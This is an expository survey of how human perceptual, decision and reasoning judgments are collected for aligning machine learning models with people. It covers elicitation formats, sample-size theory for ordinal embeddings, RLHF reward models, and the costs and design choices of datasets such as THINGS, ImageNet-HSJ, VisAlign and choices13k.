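# Why human cognitive judgments are hard to collect at scale, and what this means for aligning machine learning models with people

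## Human judgments and their use in aligning models

A human cognitive judgment is a recorded response that shows how a person perceives, compares, chooses or reasons. Researchers treat the response as data and don't score it as right or wrong. Psychologists have collected these judgments for more than a century to work out how the mind represents the world. Machine learning researchers also want them, so they can build or select models that see, choose and reason more like people. This work is part of alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave in keeping with human intentions and values.

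In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) connect a model's judgments of similarity to its values by imagining a meeting between a 16th-century alchemist and a 21st-century chemist. Both know the same substances well, but they represent them so differently that they would struggle to explain their values to each other or to draw the same lesson from an experiment they had watched together. The paper's experiments concern image classification, so the step from shared representations to shared values remains an argument by analogy.

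Alignment researchers use records of how people perceive things, make decisions and solve problems. In a typical perceptual task, people choose which two of several images are most alike. Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, give the example of a beer bottle, which people can reasonably liken to a soda because both are drinks, or to cigarettes because both are age-restricted.

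Studies of human decisions usually ask people to choose between gambles. One example comes from choices13k, a collection of such choices. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and takes away $1 with a 5% chance. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 with a 5% chance. A pays more on average ($24.65, against $21.10 for B), but a cautious participant may prefer B because it never loses money. The collection records how often participants chose each gamble. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced choices13k, and *SimBench* (2025) later turned it into test questions for language models.

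Records of problem-solving have to capture the steps as well as the outcome, because people can reach the same answer in different ways. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 3, 6, 7 and 8, one player adds them all up, while another notices that 3 times 8 is already 24 and uses up the other two numbers by multiplying by 7 minus 6.

### Ways of asking

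A stimulus is the item a person judges, such as an image, sound, gamble or text. The person's answer depends partly on the elicitation, meaning the question, response format, interface and surrounding items.

Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Words are all you need?*, showed participants two short videos and asked how similar the activities in them were, on a seven-step scale from 0 ("completely dissimilar") to 6 ("completely similar"). They averaged about five ratings for each pair. Ratings record the degree of similarity, but each participant has to use the scale consistently over as many as 85 trials, and one participant's 4 may be another's 5. *Aligned Machine* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for similarity measures, favours a simple choice between two options, citing psychological work to argue that this takes less mental effort and gives more reliable answers than a rating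 scale.

An odd-one-out task needs no rating scale. The participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which leaves the most similar pair. *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence* gives an easy and a hard example with words. Given "green", "blue" and "sour", most people would presumably drop "sour". "Green", "envy" and "unripe" come from three different categories, and more than one pairing is defensible. The task records only which pair the participant judged most similar, not how much more similar it was than the others. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) used the task with photographs of objects in *THINGS-data*, and point out that the third item sets the context for comparing the other two. This context averages out over a wide range of third items. A researcher who wants to know how people compare animals with one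 another can instead restrict all three items to animals.

To get more information from each trial, Roads and Love showed participants a central image surrounded by eight others and asked them to pick the two most similar to it, in order. One participant, shown beer bottles, chose a plastic water bottle first and a moka pot second. Eight surrounding images allow 56 ordered answers, compared with three for a triplet. Each answer implies 13 comparisons, because the first choice is judged more similar to the central image than the seven other images are, and the second more similar than the remaining six. Roads and Love chose this format because most participants find it easy and it strikes a reasonable balance between throughput and noise.

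Developers of language models mostly need judgments of text. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. This forced choice has the same form as the choice between gambles, although a response is much harder to take in at a glance than a gamble.

None of the choice formats distinguishes a slight leaning from certainty. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, therefore gave participants a slider from 0 to 100 for each answer option, then asked how confident they were in that rating, also from 0 to 100. They asked about confidence because a slider left near the middle can mean either that a remark strikes the participant as mildly supportive or that the participant has no idea. These answers can become soft labels, which record a person's graded belief or the spread of answers across people, whereas an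 ordinary label records only the top answer.

Researchers record reasoning by asking people to think aloud. In the standard procedure, which Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, participants say whatever comes to mind while they work on a problem, and experimenters study the transcript to infer how they reached the solution. For the Game of 24, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues turned each transcript into a graph. Each node is a set of numbers still available, and each link is either an operation that leads from one set to the next or one of the player's subgoals. The method also suits problems without arithmetic. Participants in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) thought aloud over story problems, diagnoses and case analyses that needed no special expertise.

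Spoken reasoning takes far longer to collect than categorical judgments. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators spent a mean of 56 to 57 seconds making a categorical judgment of an item, then 275 to 309 seconds explaining it aloud, about five times as long. These figures cover only the participants' time, not the time needed to code the transcripts.

### What alignment work does with the answers

The most direct way to use human judgments is to evaluate models against them. *CogGym* (2026) puts the trials of human experiments into a common format. Software uses this format to produce a prompt for a model and a web page for new human participants, with the same instructions, stimuli and response options. Researchers can then compare the model with the original participants trial by trial. They can also check whether new participants behave as the original ones did, because the conversion could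 easily change the question.

Other uses of human judgments use an embedding, a list of numbers that places an item as a point in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. Neural networks produce embeddings internally, but researchers can also infer one for people from their judgments, as Roads and Love do. They assume that the similarity of two images falls off exponentially with the distance d between their points, as exp(−βd), where β is a constant set to 10. The probability that a participant picks a given image first is its similarity to the central image, divided by the summed similarities of all eight. The same rule applies to the second pick, using the remaining seven. A fitting procedure then adjusts the points to make people's actual choices probable under this rule, while a further term discourages needless complexity in the solution.

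Representational alignment is the degree to which a model's internal similarities between items match those of people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths define it using questions of the form "is i closer to j than to k?". A set of n items gives n(n−1)(n−2)/2 distinct questions, and alignment is the share for which the model's embedding and a person's judgments give the same answer. For example, four images give 12 questions, and if the answers differ on three of them, alignment is 0.75.

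Researchers can also adjust vision models so that their outputs agree better with human odd-one-out choices. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work. Some methods learn only a linear transformation of an existing embedding, and others fine-tune the network itself. Both need much less computation than training from scratch, so computation is not the main constraint.

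In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare or rate responses, and developers use these judgments to fit a second model, called a reward model. It assigns each response a score r, so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. In the usual formulation, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). For two options, this is the same ratio rule that Roads and Love apply to images, with exp(r) in place of similarity. Under both rules, people's answers reflect a fixed quantity, either a distance or a score, and any variation around it is treated as chance. Much of the dispute about human judgments is over whether this describes people accurately.

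To judge how well a model predicts human answers, researchers need to know how well human answers predict each other. Inter-rater reliability measures how closely the responses of different people, or of two halves of a sample, agree. Marjieh and colleagues used the split-half method, which randomly divides the raters into two groups, averages each group's ratings for every pair of items, and correlates the two sets of averages. This correlation understates the reliability of the full sample because each group has only half the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by turning a correlation r into 2r/(1+r), so a correlation of 0.6 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.75 for the full sample.

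A noise ceiling applies the same idea to models. It is the best score a model could reach in predicting human data, given how much people disagree. Suppose 70 out of 100 people pick the banana as the odd one out in a triplet. A model that names a single item can match at most 70 of those answers, so a score of 68% on such data is very good, and a score of 95% would be a sign of an error in the test. Hebart and colleagues estimate ceilings from repeated measurements, both across different people and within the same person. A ceiling estimated across people counts all differences between individuals as noise, although for some purposes a model should capture those differences.

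### Human-like and human-level

Ying and colleagues distinguish two standards that are easily confused. A system is human-level if its accuracy on a task matches or exceeds that of people. It is human-like if its pattern of judgments resembles theirs, including the errors, the uncertainty and the spread of answers across a population. A program can be human-level but not human-like if it solves mathematical problems by methods no person uses. One that makes the same mistakes as people can be human-like even though its accuracy is lower.

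With the two gambling machines, always picking A maximises average winnings, so a system that does this performs at least as well as any person. If the task is instead to predict what people will do, the same system is wrong whenever a participant picks B. Records of human choices are therefore needed to score predictions, but they are almost irrelevant to scoring winnings.

For many tasks, the aim is not to imitate people. Ying and colleagues give theorem proving, program synthesis, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting as examples, and note that copying human error patterns may even do harm where a standard of correctness exists. They contrast these tasks with judgments of moral permissibility, social appropriateness and humour, which have no fixed answer independent of what people think. When they gave existing benchmarks for such judgments to new participants, people often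 disagreed with the official label. Even for these judgments, Ying and colleagues, like Marjieh and colleagues, warn against building people's racial or gender prejudice into models.

A shortage of human judgments is therefore a problem only for the part of AI that needs them. That part is smaller than the word "alignment" may suggest, but it includes much of what people ask conversational assistants to do.

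### The bottleneck claim and its rivals

Marjieh and colleagues write that "human judgments are the main bottleneck for machine-learning methods based on similarity". They reason that if every pair of items needs a rating, the number of ratings grows with the square of the number of items, so 50,000 images would require about 1.25 billion. Ying and colleagues make a milder claim about benchmarks of human-like behaviour, which is that collecting judgments is "inherently resource-intensive in terms of time and cost", especially when each item needs detailed answers on several attributes. They doubt that online recruitment platforms fully solve the problem, since these may introduce sampling biases. Neither group claims that a lack of human judgments is what holds back alignment in general.

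Taken at face value, both claims mean that there are too few judgments. If so, models should predict people better as more judgments are collected, until they approach the noise ceiling, and more funding or better sampling would lead to progress.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators' responses often do not reflect genuine preferences, although RLHF assumes they do. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, form preferences on the spot from cues in the context, and interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the field must establish whether responses are preferences before asking how to combine them. If they are right, collecting more of the same answers only gives a more precise estimate of something other than preferences. Ying and colleagues raise a related concern about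 perception and reasoning tasks. Answers may vary because the stimulus is ambiguous or because the question is badly worded, and the two problems need different remedies.

Marjieh and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer human judgments. People describe each item once instead of comparing every pair, and a language model computes the similarity of the descriptions, so the human work grows only in proportion to the number of items. Pretrained vision or audio networks reduce this work further, since they need almost no new judgments. If such substitutes are good enough, the shortage of human judgments does not matter much.

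The third diagnosis is connected to the second, because researchers test a substitute by comparing it with human judgments. If those judgments do not measure what researchers assume, a substitute that reproduces them perfectly has the same fault. Different diagnoses may well hold for different material. Ghafouri and colleagues think that invalid responses are common for judgments about values in particular, so ratings of vegetables and armchairs could be valid and merely expensive to collect.

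## How many judgments are needed in theory

If the only problem is that there are too few human judgments, then some number of them should be enough. That number depends partly on how many items there are, but far more on what a researcher is willing to assume about what one answer implies about another.

### Counting every question

Suppose first that no answer can be inferred from the others, so people have to judge every pair. Each of N items can be paired with N−1 others, but N(N−1) counts every pair twice, so there are N(N−1)/2 pairs to judge. This formula holds only if beer is as similar to soda as soda is to beer. If the direction of the comparison matters, the number of judgments doubles.

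For odd-one-out questions, there are N(N−1)(N−2) ways to pick three of N items in order. Each set of three appears in six orders, so there are N(N−1)(N−2)/6 triplets, assuming that an item's position on the screen makes no difference. Each triplet contains three "closer to" questions, because any of the three items can be the point of reference, but an odd-one-out judgment answers only two of them. If a participant drops the banana from a banana, a lemon and a lime, this implies that the lemon is closer to the lime than to the banana, and that the lime is closer to the lemon than to the banana. It does not show whether the banana is closer to the lemon or to the lime.

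Doubling the number of items, N, multiplies the pairs by about four and the triplets by about eight. Marjieh and colleagues collected five answers per pair and paid participants $9 to $12 an hour. With five answers per pair, an assumed 5 seconds per answer and a wage of $12 an hour, rating all 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 images would take about 8.7 million hours and cost about $104 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than 4,300 years of full-time work.

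Triplets become unaffordable at much smaller collection sizes than pairs do. The 1,854 objects in the THINGS collection, which Hebart and colleagues used, form about 1.06 billion triplets, nearly as many as the pairs in a collection 27 times the size. Collecting one answer per triplet would cost about $18 million at the same rates.

Describing single items is far cheaper. Ten descriptions of each of the 50,000 images, at an assumed 30 seconds each, would take about 4,200 hours and cost about $50,000, roughly a two-thousandth of the price of rating the pairs. Even at two minutes per description, the cost would be only $200,000. The saving is useful only if similarities computed from the descriptions are close to people's own similarity judgments.

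### Repeating a question

A researcher pays for five answers per pair because one answer gives little information. If a share p of the population would choose an option, the share in a random sample of n people varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many people. The error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.22 with 5 people, 0.07 with 50 and 0.035 with 200. If 60% of the population prefers gamble A, a random sample of five people will show a majority for B about 32% of the time.

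For ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters. Let r be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variation in one person's ratings that reflects real differences between the items. Averaging leaves that part of the variation unchanged and divides the rest, 1−r, by k, so the reliability of the average is r/(r + (1−r)/k) = kr/(1 + (k−1)r). With k = 2, this is the split-half correction. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, averaging 5 raters raises it to about 0.68 and averaging 20 raises it to about 0.90. Reaching 0.95 takes 45 raters.

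Both formulas assume that respondents err independently, so neither covers an error that everyone shares.

How many repeats a study needs also depends on what the answers are for. A soft label for a particular image requires many answers about that image. A researcher who only wants a map of the items can spread the same number of answers over different questions, because every question that involves an item helps to place it on the map.

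### What a shared map would save

The totals fall sharply if similarity has a simple structure. Suppose people answer according to the distances in an embedding, or map, with d dimensions. In *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) proved that the minimum number of "closer to" questions needed to determine the answers to all the others then grows at least as fast as d N log N.

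The proof adds items one at a time. If ten items are already placed on a flat map (d = 2), placing an eleventh requires at least ranking the ten by their distance from it. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, but a flat map rules out most of them. For each pair of placed items, the points equally far from both form a line, which separates the positions closer to one item from those closer to the other. The 45 lines cut the map into 916 regions, and every point within a region gives the same ranking. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so finding the right region takes at least 10 questions. If all 3.6 million orders were still possible, finding the right one would take at least 22.

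In d dimensions, the number of rankings that k placed items allow grows like k to the power 2d, so each new item requires on the order of d log k questions. Over all N items, this adds up to on the order of d N log N. The following table compares the totals, using d = 10 as an example. The formula does not specify a multiplier, so the last row uses a multiplier of 1, which is on the low side for a strict minimum.

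| Questions | 1,854 objects | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, N(N−1)/2 | 1.7 million | 1.25 billion |
| Odd-one-out triplets, N(N−1)(N−2)/6 | 1.06 billion | 20.8 trillion |
| "Closer to" questions, N(N−1)(N−2)/2 | 3.2 billion | 62.5 trillion |
| d N log₂ N, with d = 10 | 200,000 | 7.8 million |

At 5 seconds per answer and $12 an hour, one answer to each of the 7.8 million questions would cost about $130,000. With 50 dimensions, it would cost $650,000.

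Marjieh and colleagues cite this result as the low end of what classical methods require, but it is only a minimum. Jamieson and Nowak conjecture, but do not prove, that questions on the order of d N log N are enough. In their simulations, with up to 30 points in one, two or three dimensions, the number of questions needed to add another point grew slowly enough to fit the conjecture. Anderton, Pavlu and Aslam later built a method that uses comparisons on this order, described in *Revealing the Basis* (2018), but its maps are of lower quality than the best maps from slower methods. According to *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019), there was no theory of the distortion in maps built from far fewer answers.

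### Choosing the next question

The saving also depends on which questions people answer. Jamieson and Nowak show that if a researcher draws questions at random, the number needed to settle every comparison grows with the cube of N, so people have to answer almost all of them. This is because at least d boundaries enclose the region that holds a new item, and the sample has to include the question for each boundary. The probability that a random half of the questions includes all the ones needed is at most a quarter in two dimensions and less than one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

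Active selection avoids this by using earlier answers to decide what to ask next. In Jamieson and Nowak's version, a program takes the items in random order and places each one in a ranking by binary search, comparing it first with the middle of the existing ranking, then with the middle of the remaining half. For each comparison, the program checks whether some arrangement of points fits all the answers so far plus a "yes", and whether one fits them plus a "no". If both arrangements exist, the program asks a person. If only one exists, it records the implied answer and moves on.

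Some judgments can be inferred from others. Suppose a participant judges a banana closer to a lemon than to a lime, and the lemon closer to the lime than to the banana. The distance from lemon to lime is then shorter than the distance from lemon to banana, which is shorter than the distance from banana to lime. The lime must therefore be closer to the lemon than to the banana, so nobody has to be asked that question. This inference holds in any number of dimensions. Many more answers can be inferred when the number of dimensions is low, because each item has fewer possible positions.

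Far fewer random questions are needed if the map only has to predict new answers well on average. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) bounds how much more prediction error such a map has than the true map, allowing for participants' mistakes. With S answers to randomly drawn questions, the bound is proportional to √(d N log N / S). On the order of d N log N answers are therefore enough to start predicting well, although halving the bound takes four times as many.

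The two results are compatible because the questions that require exhaustive sampling are mostly near-ties, where an item is almost equally far from two others. Wrong answers to these questions lower average accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy is presumably what matters for most uses in alignment, so the cubic figure is a poor guide to how many judgments a project needs.

When answers contain errors, a program can no longer rule arrangements in or out, and the usual approach is to choose the question expected to provide the most information. Crowd Kernel Learning picks the triplet whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about where the reference item lies. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) describes this method as the state of the art for triplets at the time.

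Roads and Love applied the idea to the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using trials that show a central image and eight others. There are more than 10³⁶ such trials, and in most of them the nine images have nothing in common, so participants would choose almost at random. The program therefore selects trials using a rough map in which every image has a range of likely positions. It draws 828 central images, favouring those with the most uncertain positions. For each one, it assembles 10,000 candidate trials from the 500 nearest images on the current map, estimates how much each trial would reduce the uncertainty, and keeps the best three. Another 828 trials combine two near neighbours with six images from elsewhere, to detect any image that is misplaced on the map. After participants respond, the program refits the map and repeats the process.

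Roads and Love's results allow a rough check on the theory. Each trial has 56 possible answers, so it carries at most log₂ 56, or 5.8, times as much information as a yes-or-no question. The 25,273 trials they collected for a starting set of 1,000 images therefore carried at most as much information as about 147,000 yes-or-no answers, and the 384,277 trials for the full set at most as much as 2.2 million. With ten dimensions, the formula d N log₂ N gives about 100,000 for the small set and 7.8 million for the full one. The map of 1,000 images settled as data came in, while the map of 50,000 had not. This fits the formula, but the ten dimensions are an assumption, and a map can settle without getting every comparison right.

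### Choices between gambles

Decision problems are made by combining numbers rather than drawn from a list of N items. A choice between two gambles with two outcomes each involves four payoffs and two probabilities, and ten possible values for each of these six numbers give a million problems. If 50 people answer each problem at 5 seconds a choice, the cost is about $830,000. Describing every problem in two ways, once as gains and once as losses avoided, doubles it. The problems in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* have 12 parameters, because one gamble can lead to a lottery with several further outcomes, and just five values for each parameter would give 244 million problems. According to that paper, two earlier collections stopped at 90 and 210 problems because each problem needed so many participants.

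A theory of choice can reduce the number of judgments needed for gambles, as the map does for similarity. If everyone maximised average winnings, researchers would need no data. In prospect theory, the best-known account of how people depart from this, the value of a gamble is the sum of π(p)v(x) over its outcomes, where v turns each payoff x into a subjective value and π adjusts its probability p. If the theory were exact and everyone had the same v and π, researchers could estimate both functions from a modest number of well-chosen gambles and then predict choices for the rest of the grid.

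No existing theory is that good, and measuring a theory's error also takes many problems. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* shows this by resampling choices13k. The measured error of a leading theory varied widely across samples of 210 problems but was much more stable across samples of about 6,500.

A fixed budget therefore has to be divided between adding problems and adding people per problem. The choices13k dataset favours breadth, with an average of 16 people for each of 13,006 problems. If each person contributes one choice, the standard error of the proportion choosing each option is 0.125 on a problem where people split evenly. This is tolerable for training a model on all the problems, because errors on neighbouring problems partly cancel out, but a claim about any single problem doesn't benefit from that averaging.

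Payoffs and probabilities lie on a scale, so a model can interpolate between $20 and $30, but the ways of phrasing a question have no such scale. Varying the wording therefore multiplies the number of judgments needed, and so does varying the surrounding context, for both gambles and images.

### If answers are noisy or people differ

The large savings require a map that is low-dimensional, stable and common to all participants. Jamieson and Nowak assume that the items fit d dimensions without a single violation, but they write that this "should never be expected to be true in practice", especially when people give the answers.

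The number of judgments needed depends heavily on the dimension d. An arrangement in about N dimensions can satisfy almost any set of answers, so few answers could be inferred from the others and the program would have to ask nearly every question. Researchers don't know d in advance, so Roads and Love chose it by testing which number of dimensions best predicted trials they had withheld from the fitting.

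Stability can fail even in the example of the three fruits. A participant might match the banana with the lemon by colour, then match the lemon with the lime because both are citrus fruits. The two answers then rely on different kinds of distance, so they do not determine the answer to the third question. A program that infers the third answer anyway saves a question but may record a judgment that nobody would have given.

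Random error is easier to deal with. Jamieson and Nowak estimate that their method can tolerate answers that are only probably correct if the number of judgments grows by another factor of log N, about 16 for 50,000 images. With ten dimensions, this raises the cost from $130,000 to roughly $2 million, still only 2% of the cost of rating all pairs.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths derive a finer correction from information theory. If a share ε of answers is reversed, each new item needs on the order of d log N / (1 − H(ε)) questions, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1−ε) log₂(1−ε). The number of questions roughly doubles when 10% of answers are reversed, and rises 3.6-fold at 20%, more than eightfold at 30% and 34-fold at 40%. At 50%, the answers carry no information, so no number of questions is enough. Active selection tends to raise ε because it picks questions whose answers are hard to predict. Roads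 and Love guarded against this by making an image less likely to be the central one again the more often it had already been used that way.

Differences between people are harder to put into a formula, because their effect depends on what people share. In the mildest case, everyone has the same map of the items but a different favourite spot on it. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who ranks items by their closeness to such a spot. Ordinary sorting takes about N log₂ N comparisons, or 10,000 for 1,000 items. If the map already exists and has d dimensions, slightly more than d log N well-chosen comparisons are enough on average, which is on the order of 100 when d is ten. *Active Embedding Search via Noisy Paired Comparisons* extends the approach to a user whose answers contain errors, and in simulations the questions chosen by its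 method located the user's spot better than random ones. In this case, most of the judgments are needed to build the map, and adding another person takes few more.

If people have different maps, the number of judgments needed for one map is multiplied by the number of maps, and pooled answers may not fit any map. Take three items, A, B and C, and three equally large groups of people. For the first group, A and B are the most similar pair, followed by A and C, then B and C. The second group puts A and C first, then B and C, then A and B. The third puts B and C first, then A and B, then A and C. Each group is consistent, yet two thirds of all participants find A closer to B than to C, two thirds find C closer to A than to B, and two thirds find B closer to C than to A. To match all three majorities, the distance AB would have to be shorter than AC, AC shorter than BC, and BC shorter than AB.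 No arrangement of points in any number of dimensions can do that, and collecting more answers only confirms the same majorities.

Correcting for random error would mean treating the dissenting third as mistakes and asking about 12 times as many questions. A researcher needs many answers from the same person to find out that there are three groups, and large datasets rarely include that many. The median participant in Roads and Love's study contributed 0.01% of the trials, or about one ten-minute session. Mapping 1,000 images in ten dimensions for one person would take on the order of 100,000 "closer to" answers, or about 140 hours of that person's time.

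## What large collections of perceptual judgments and choices required

People who compile a large collection of judgments have to decide which questions to ask, how many people should answer each one, and which answers to throw away. These decisions limit what anyone can later learn from the data, often more than the total number of judgments does.

The odd-one-out judgments that Hebart and colleagues gathered for the THINGS objects are the largest collection of perceptual judgments discussed here. Roads and Love's ImageNet-HSJ covers far more photographs with far fewer judgments. In *VisAlign* (2023), Lee, Kim and colleagues instead asked 134 people about each of a few hundred animal photographs degraded by cropping, blurring, darkening or other changes. The judgments in *Aligned Machine* came from members of the public who answered posts on social media. An earlier collection, CIFAR-10H,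 from Peterson and colleagues' *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), records how people's labels varied for 10,000 small photographs.

The main collection of decisions is choices13k. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Psych-101, which pools data from 160 existing experiments on decisions, learning, memory and other topics.

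| Collection | Items | Judgments kept | Participants | Answers per question | Pay | Exclusions | Share of possible questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS triplets | 1,854 objects | 4,699,160 | 12,340 | Mostly 1 | $0.10 per 20 trials | 14.8% of trials | 0.4% of triplets |
| ImageNet-HSJ | 50,000 photographs | 384,277 | 5,572 | 1 or a few | About $8 an hour | Sessions scoring under 50% on catch trials | 0.000008% of "closer to" questions |
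| VisAlign | 200 degraded photographs per test set | About 26,800 per test set | 134 per photograph | 134 | $0.05 per survey | Wrong answers on clear distractors | 22% of test photographs |
| Aligned Machine | 872 comparisons | 2,875 | 115 | 3.3 on average | None described | Incomplete, duplicate or invalid sessions | The whole prepared pool |
| choices13k | 13,006 problems | 242,879 | Roughly 10,000 to 12,000 | About 16 people | $0.75 plus bonus | Same side of the screen in over 80% of trials | 13% of a generated pool |
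| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 photographs | 511,400 | About 2,570 | About 51 | $1.50 per 200 photographs | Failed attention checks | All photographs |
| Psych-101 | 160 experiments | 10,681,650 | 60,092 | Varies | Varies | As in the original studies | No fixed total |

The number of participants for choices13k is estimated from the 20 problems each person faced. The share for ImageNet-HSJ is based on the roughly 5 million comparisons its trials imply.

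### Choosing the questions

Hebart and colleagues chose triplets at random, but made sure that every pair of objects came up about equally often. Each pair appears in eight triplets on average, nearly always with a different third object. Eight answers give only a rough estimate for a single pair. If people keep two objects together a third of the time, the standard error of that share is about 0.17. The researchers therefore fitted a map to all the answers and used its predictions to calculate the similarity of each pair. This works because each object appears in about 7,400 trials, which is enough to estimate its position on the map even though almost no triplet was judged more than once.

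Each photograph in ImageNet-HSJ appears in only about 69 trials. Roads and Love compensated with active selection, but the program favours close neighbours, so the collected trials are not a random sample. They also drew a random set of trials to test the map's predictions, but nine random photographs rarely include two that are much alike. The test can therefore show whether the map separates fire engines from parrots, but it gives little evidence of whether the map orders the parrots correctly. The starting set of 1,000 images is also biased. For each ImageNet class, Roads and Love took the photograph that a trained network classified most confidently, which probably favours clear, typical examples.

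*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* drew the problems for its choices13k dataset uniformly at random from about 100,000 program-generated ones. Earlier prediction competitions had deliberately included gambles known to make people depart from expected-value reasoning. A random draw represents the whole space of problems more fairly, but presumably contains fewer of the classic puzzles that theories of choice were built to explain.

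In Aligned Machine, participants compared two pairs of items in each question. A program paired words at random from an existing vocabulary list and showed each word as text or as a photograph. Two random words seldom have much in common, so in many trials participants probably had to judge which of two barely related pairs was more closely related.

### How many people should answer

Unusually, Lee and colleagues derived their number of annotators from sampling theory. Participants chose between ten mammals and an eleventh option for "none", "uncertain" or "unrecognizable". To estimate the share p choosing an option to within a margin ξ at about 95% confidence, a survey needs at least 4p(1−p)/ξ² + 1 people. Lee and colleagues set ξ to 0.05 and p to 1/11, as if people spread their answers evenly over the 11 options. This gives 133.2, which rounds up to 134 people.

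The assumed value of p makes the sample too small. With p at 1/2, the formula gives 401 people. With 134 people, the margin for an evenly divided photograph is about 8.7 percentage points. The margin stays within the promised 5 points only for options that fewer than about 9% or more than about 91% of people choose. The survey was meant for photographs that divide people, and its estimates for those are less precise than promised, although still much more precise than 16 or even 51 answers would give.

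The 134 answers also cover only part of the dataset. VisAlign has two test sets of 900 photographs, one public and one held back. In each set, Lee and colleagues surveyed people about the 200 degraded photographs and labeled the other 700 themselves, after selecting images they expected everyone to agree on. They write that surveying all 1,800 would have taken a "tremendous amount of time and money". At their own rate of $0.05 for 25 photographs (35 in another passage, perhaps counting the 10 distractors in each survey), the pay would have been about $480. At 5 seconds per photograph and $12 an hour, including the distractors, it would have been about $5,600. Neither sum covers rejected answers or the platform's commission, but wages alone hardly explain why they surveyed people only about the degraded photographs.

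In *Aligned Machine*, the number of answers per question was largely an accident of the design. Its sessions gave equal weight to text pairs, image pairs and mixed pairs, but the pool held 100 text comparisons, 100 image comparisons and 672 mixed ones. The text and image comparisons therefore received nine or ten answers each, while the mixed ones averaged 1.4. The paper scores an embedding model by how often it agrees with individual answers. Most mixed comparisons have too few answers to tell whether a disagreement means that the model is wrong or that the participant held a minority view.

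Hebart and colleagues spread nearly all their trials over different triplets to build the map, and set aside about 125,000, or 2.7%, to measure agreement on a few thousand repeated triplets. For one set of these, the same participant saw each triplet twice within a task, at least 16 trials apart. Repeating triplets for the same participant adds few trials to a large study, and without these repeats a researcher can't separate differences between people from inconsistency within one person.

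### When to stop collecting

The THINGS collection grew in two stages, which makes it possible to see what the extra judgments added. In the first stage, *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used 1.46 million judgments to fit a map with 49 dimensions, such as how colourful or how animal-like an object is. Accuracy in predicting new choices had levelled off by then, but the number of dimensions was still growing with the amount of data.

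Before the second stage, the researchers refitted the map to subsets of the first 1.4 million trials, in steps of 100,000, and extrapolated how the number of dimensions would grow with more data. They predicted that it would reach roughly 66.5 at 4.5 to 5 million trials and level off at about 67.5, so they set that range of trials as their target. The map fitted to the full collection has 66 dimensions.

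Collecting more than three times as many judgments did not make the map better at predicting choices overall. Its accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.6% for the smaller collection, and both figures were a few points below the noise ceiling. The map did become more detailed. Some mixed dimensions split, for instance into separate ones for plants and the colour green, and a food dimension narrowed to desserts. The new map also agreed better with seven of eight separate datasets of similarity ratings within categories such as animals or furniture, and the correlation rose by 0.041 on average.

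The additional trials cost about $20,000 in pay. Hebart and colleagues conclude that collecting more of the same judgments may not justify the cost, and suggest that future work study differences between individuals, similarity within categories and senses other than vision. For everyday objects and this one question, then, the number of judgments is no longer the main limit, but that conclusion does not carry over to other stimuli. *Core dimensions of human material perception* covers 600 photographs of 200 materials, and deriving its 36 dimensions took another 1.8 million judgments, about 5% of the possible triplets.

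Data collection for ImageNet-HSJ stopped earlier relative to the size of the set. When Roads and Love fitted two maps to the same data, the similarities on the two maps had a rank correlation of 0.81 for the starting set of 1,000 photographs, but only 0.62 for all 50,000. The photographs in the starting set had appeared in about 227 trials each. Giving every photograph that many appearances would take about 1.3 million trials and $34,000 in pay. If the number needed per photograph also grows with the logarithm of the number of photographs, as the theory suggests, it would take about 2 million trials and $53,000. The true numbers may be higher, because the full set has 50 photographs of each class and telling these apart takes finer judgments. Even so, the cost is well within an ordinary research grant.

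The raw answers are useful even without a settled map. Roads and Love measured how often various image-recognition networks matched the comparisons implied by people's answers. ResNet50, the best performer, matched 75.2% of the full set, compared with 80.7% for a map fitted to the answers. A few hundred thousand well-chosen judgments were enough to show that networks better at naming objects did not agree better with people.

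### Pay and screening

Hebart and colleagues paid half a cent per THINGS trial, or about $27,600 for the 5.5 million trials they collected before exclusions. With a median response time of 2.8 seconds and a half-second pause between trials, workers earned about $5.40 an hour. Roads and Love paid about 2.7 cents per trial, or roughly $10,000 in total. VisAlign paid $0.05 for 35 photographs, which comes to about $1.70 an hour if each takes 3 seconds. These collections cost little partly because wages were low. At $12 an hour, the THINGS trials would have cost about $61,500.

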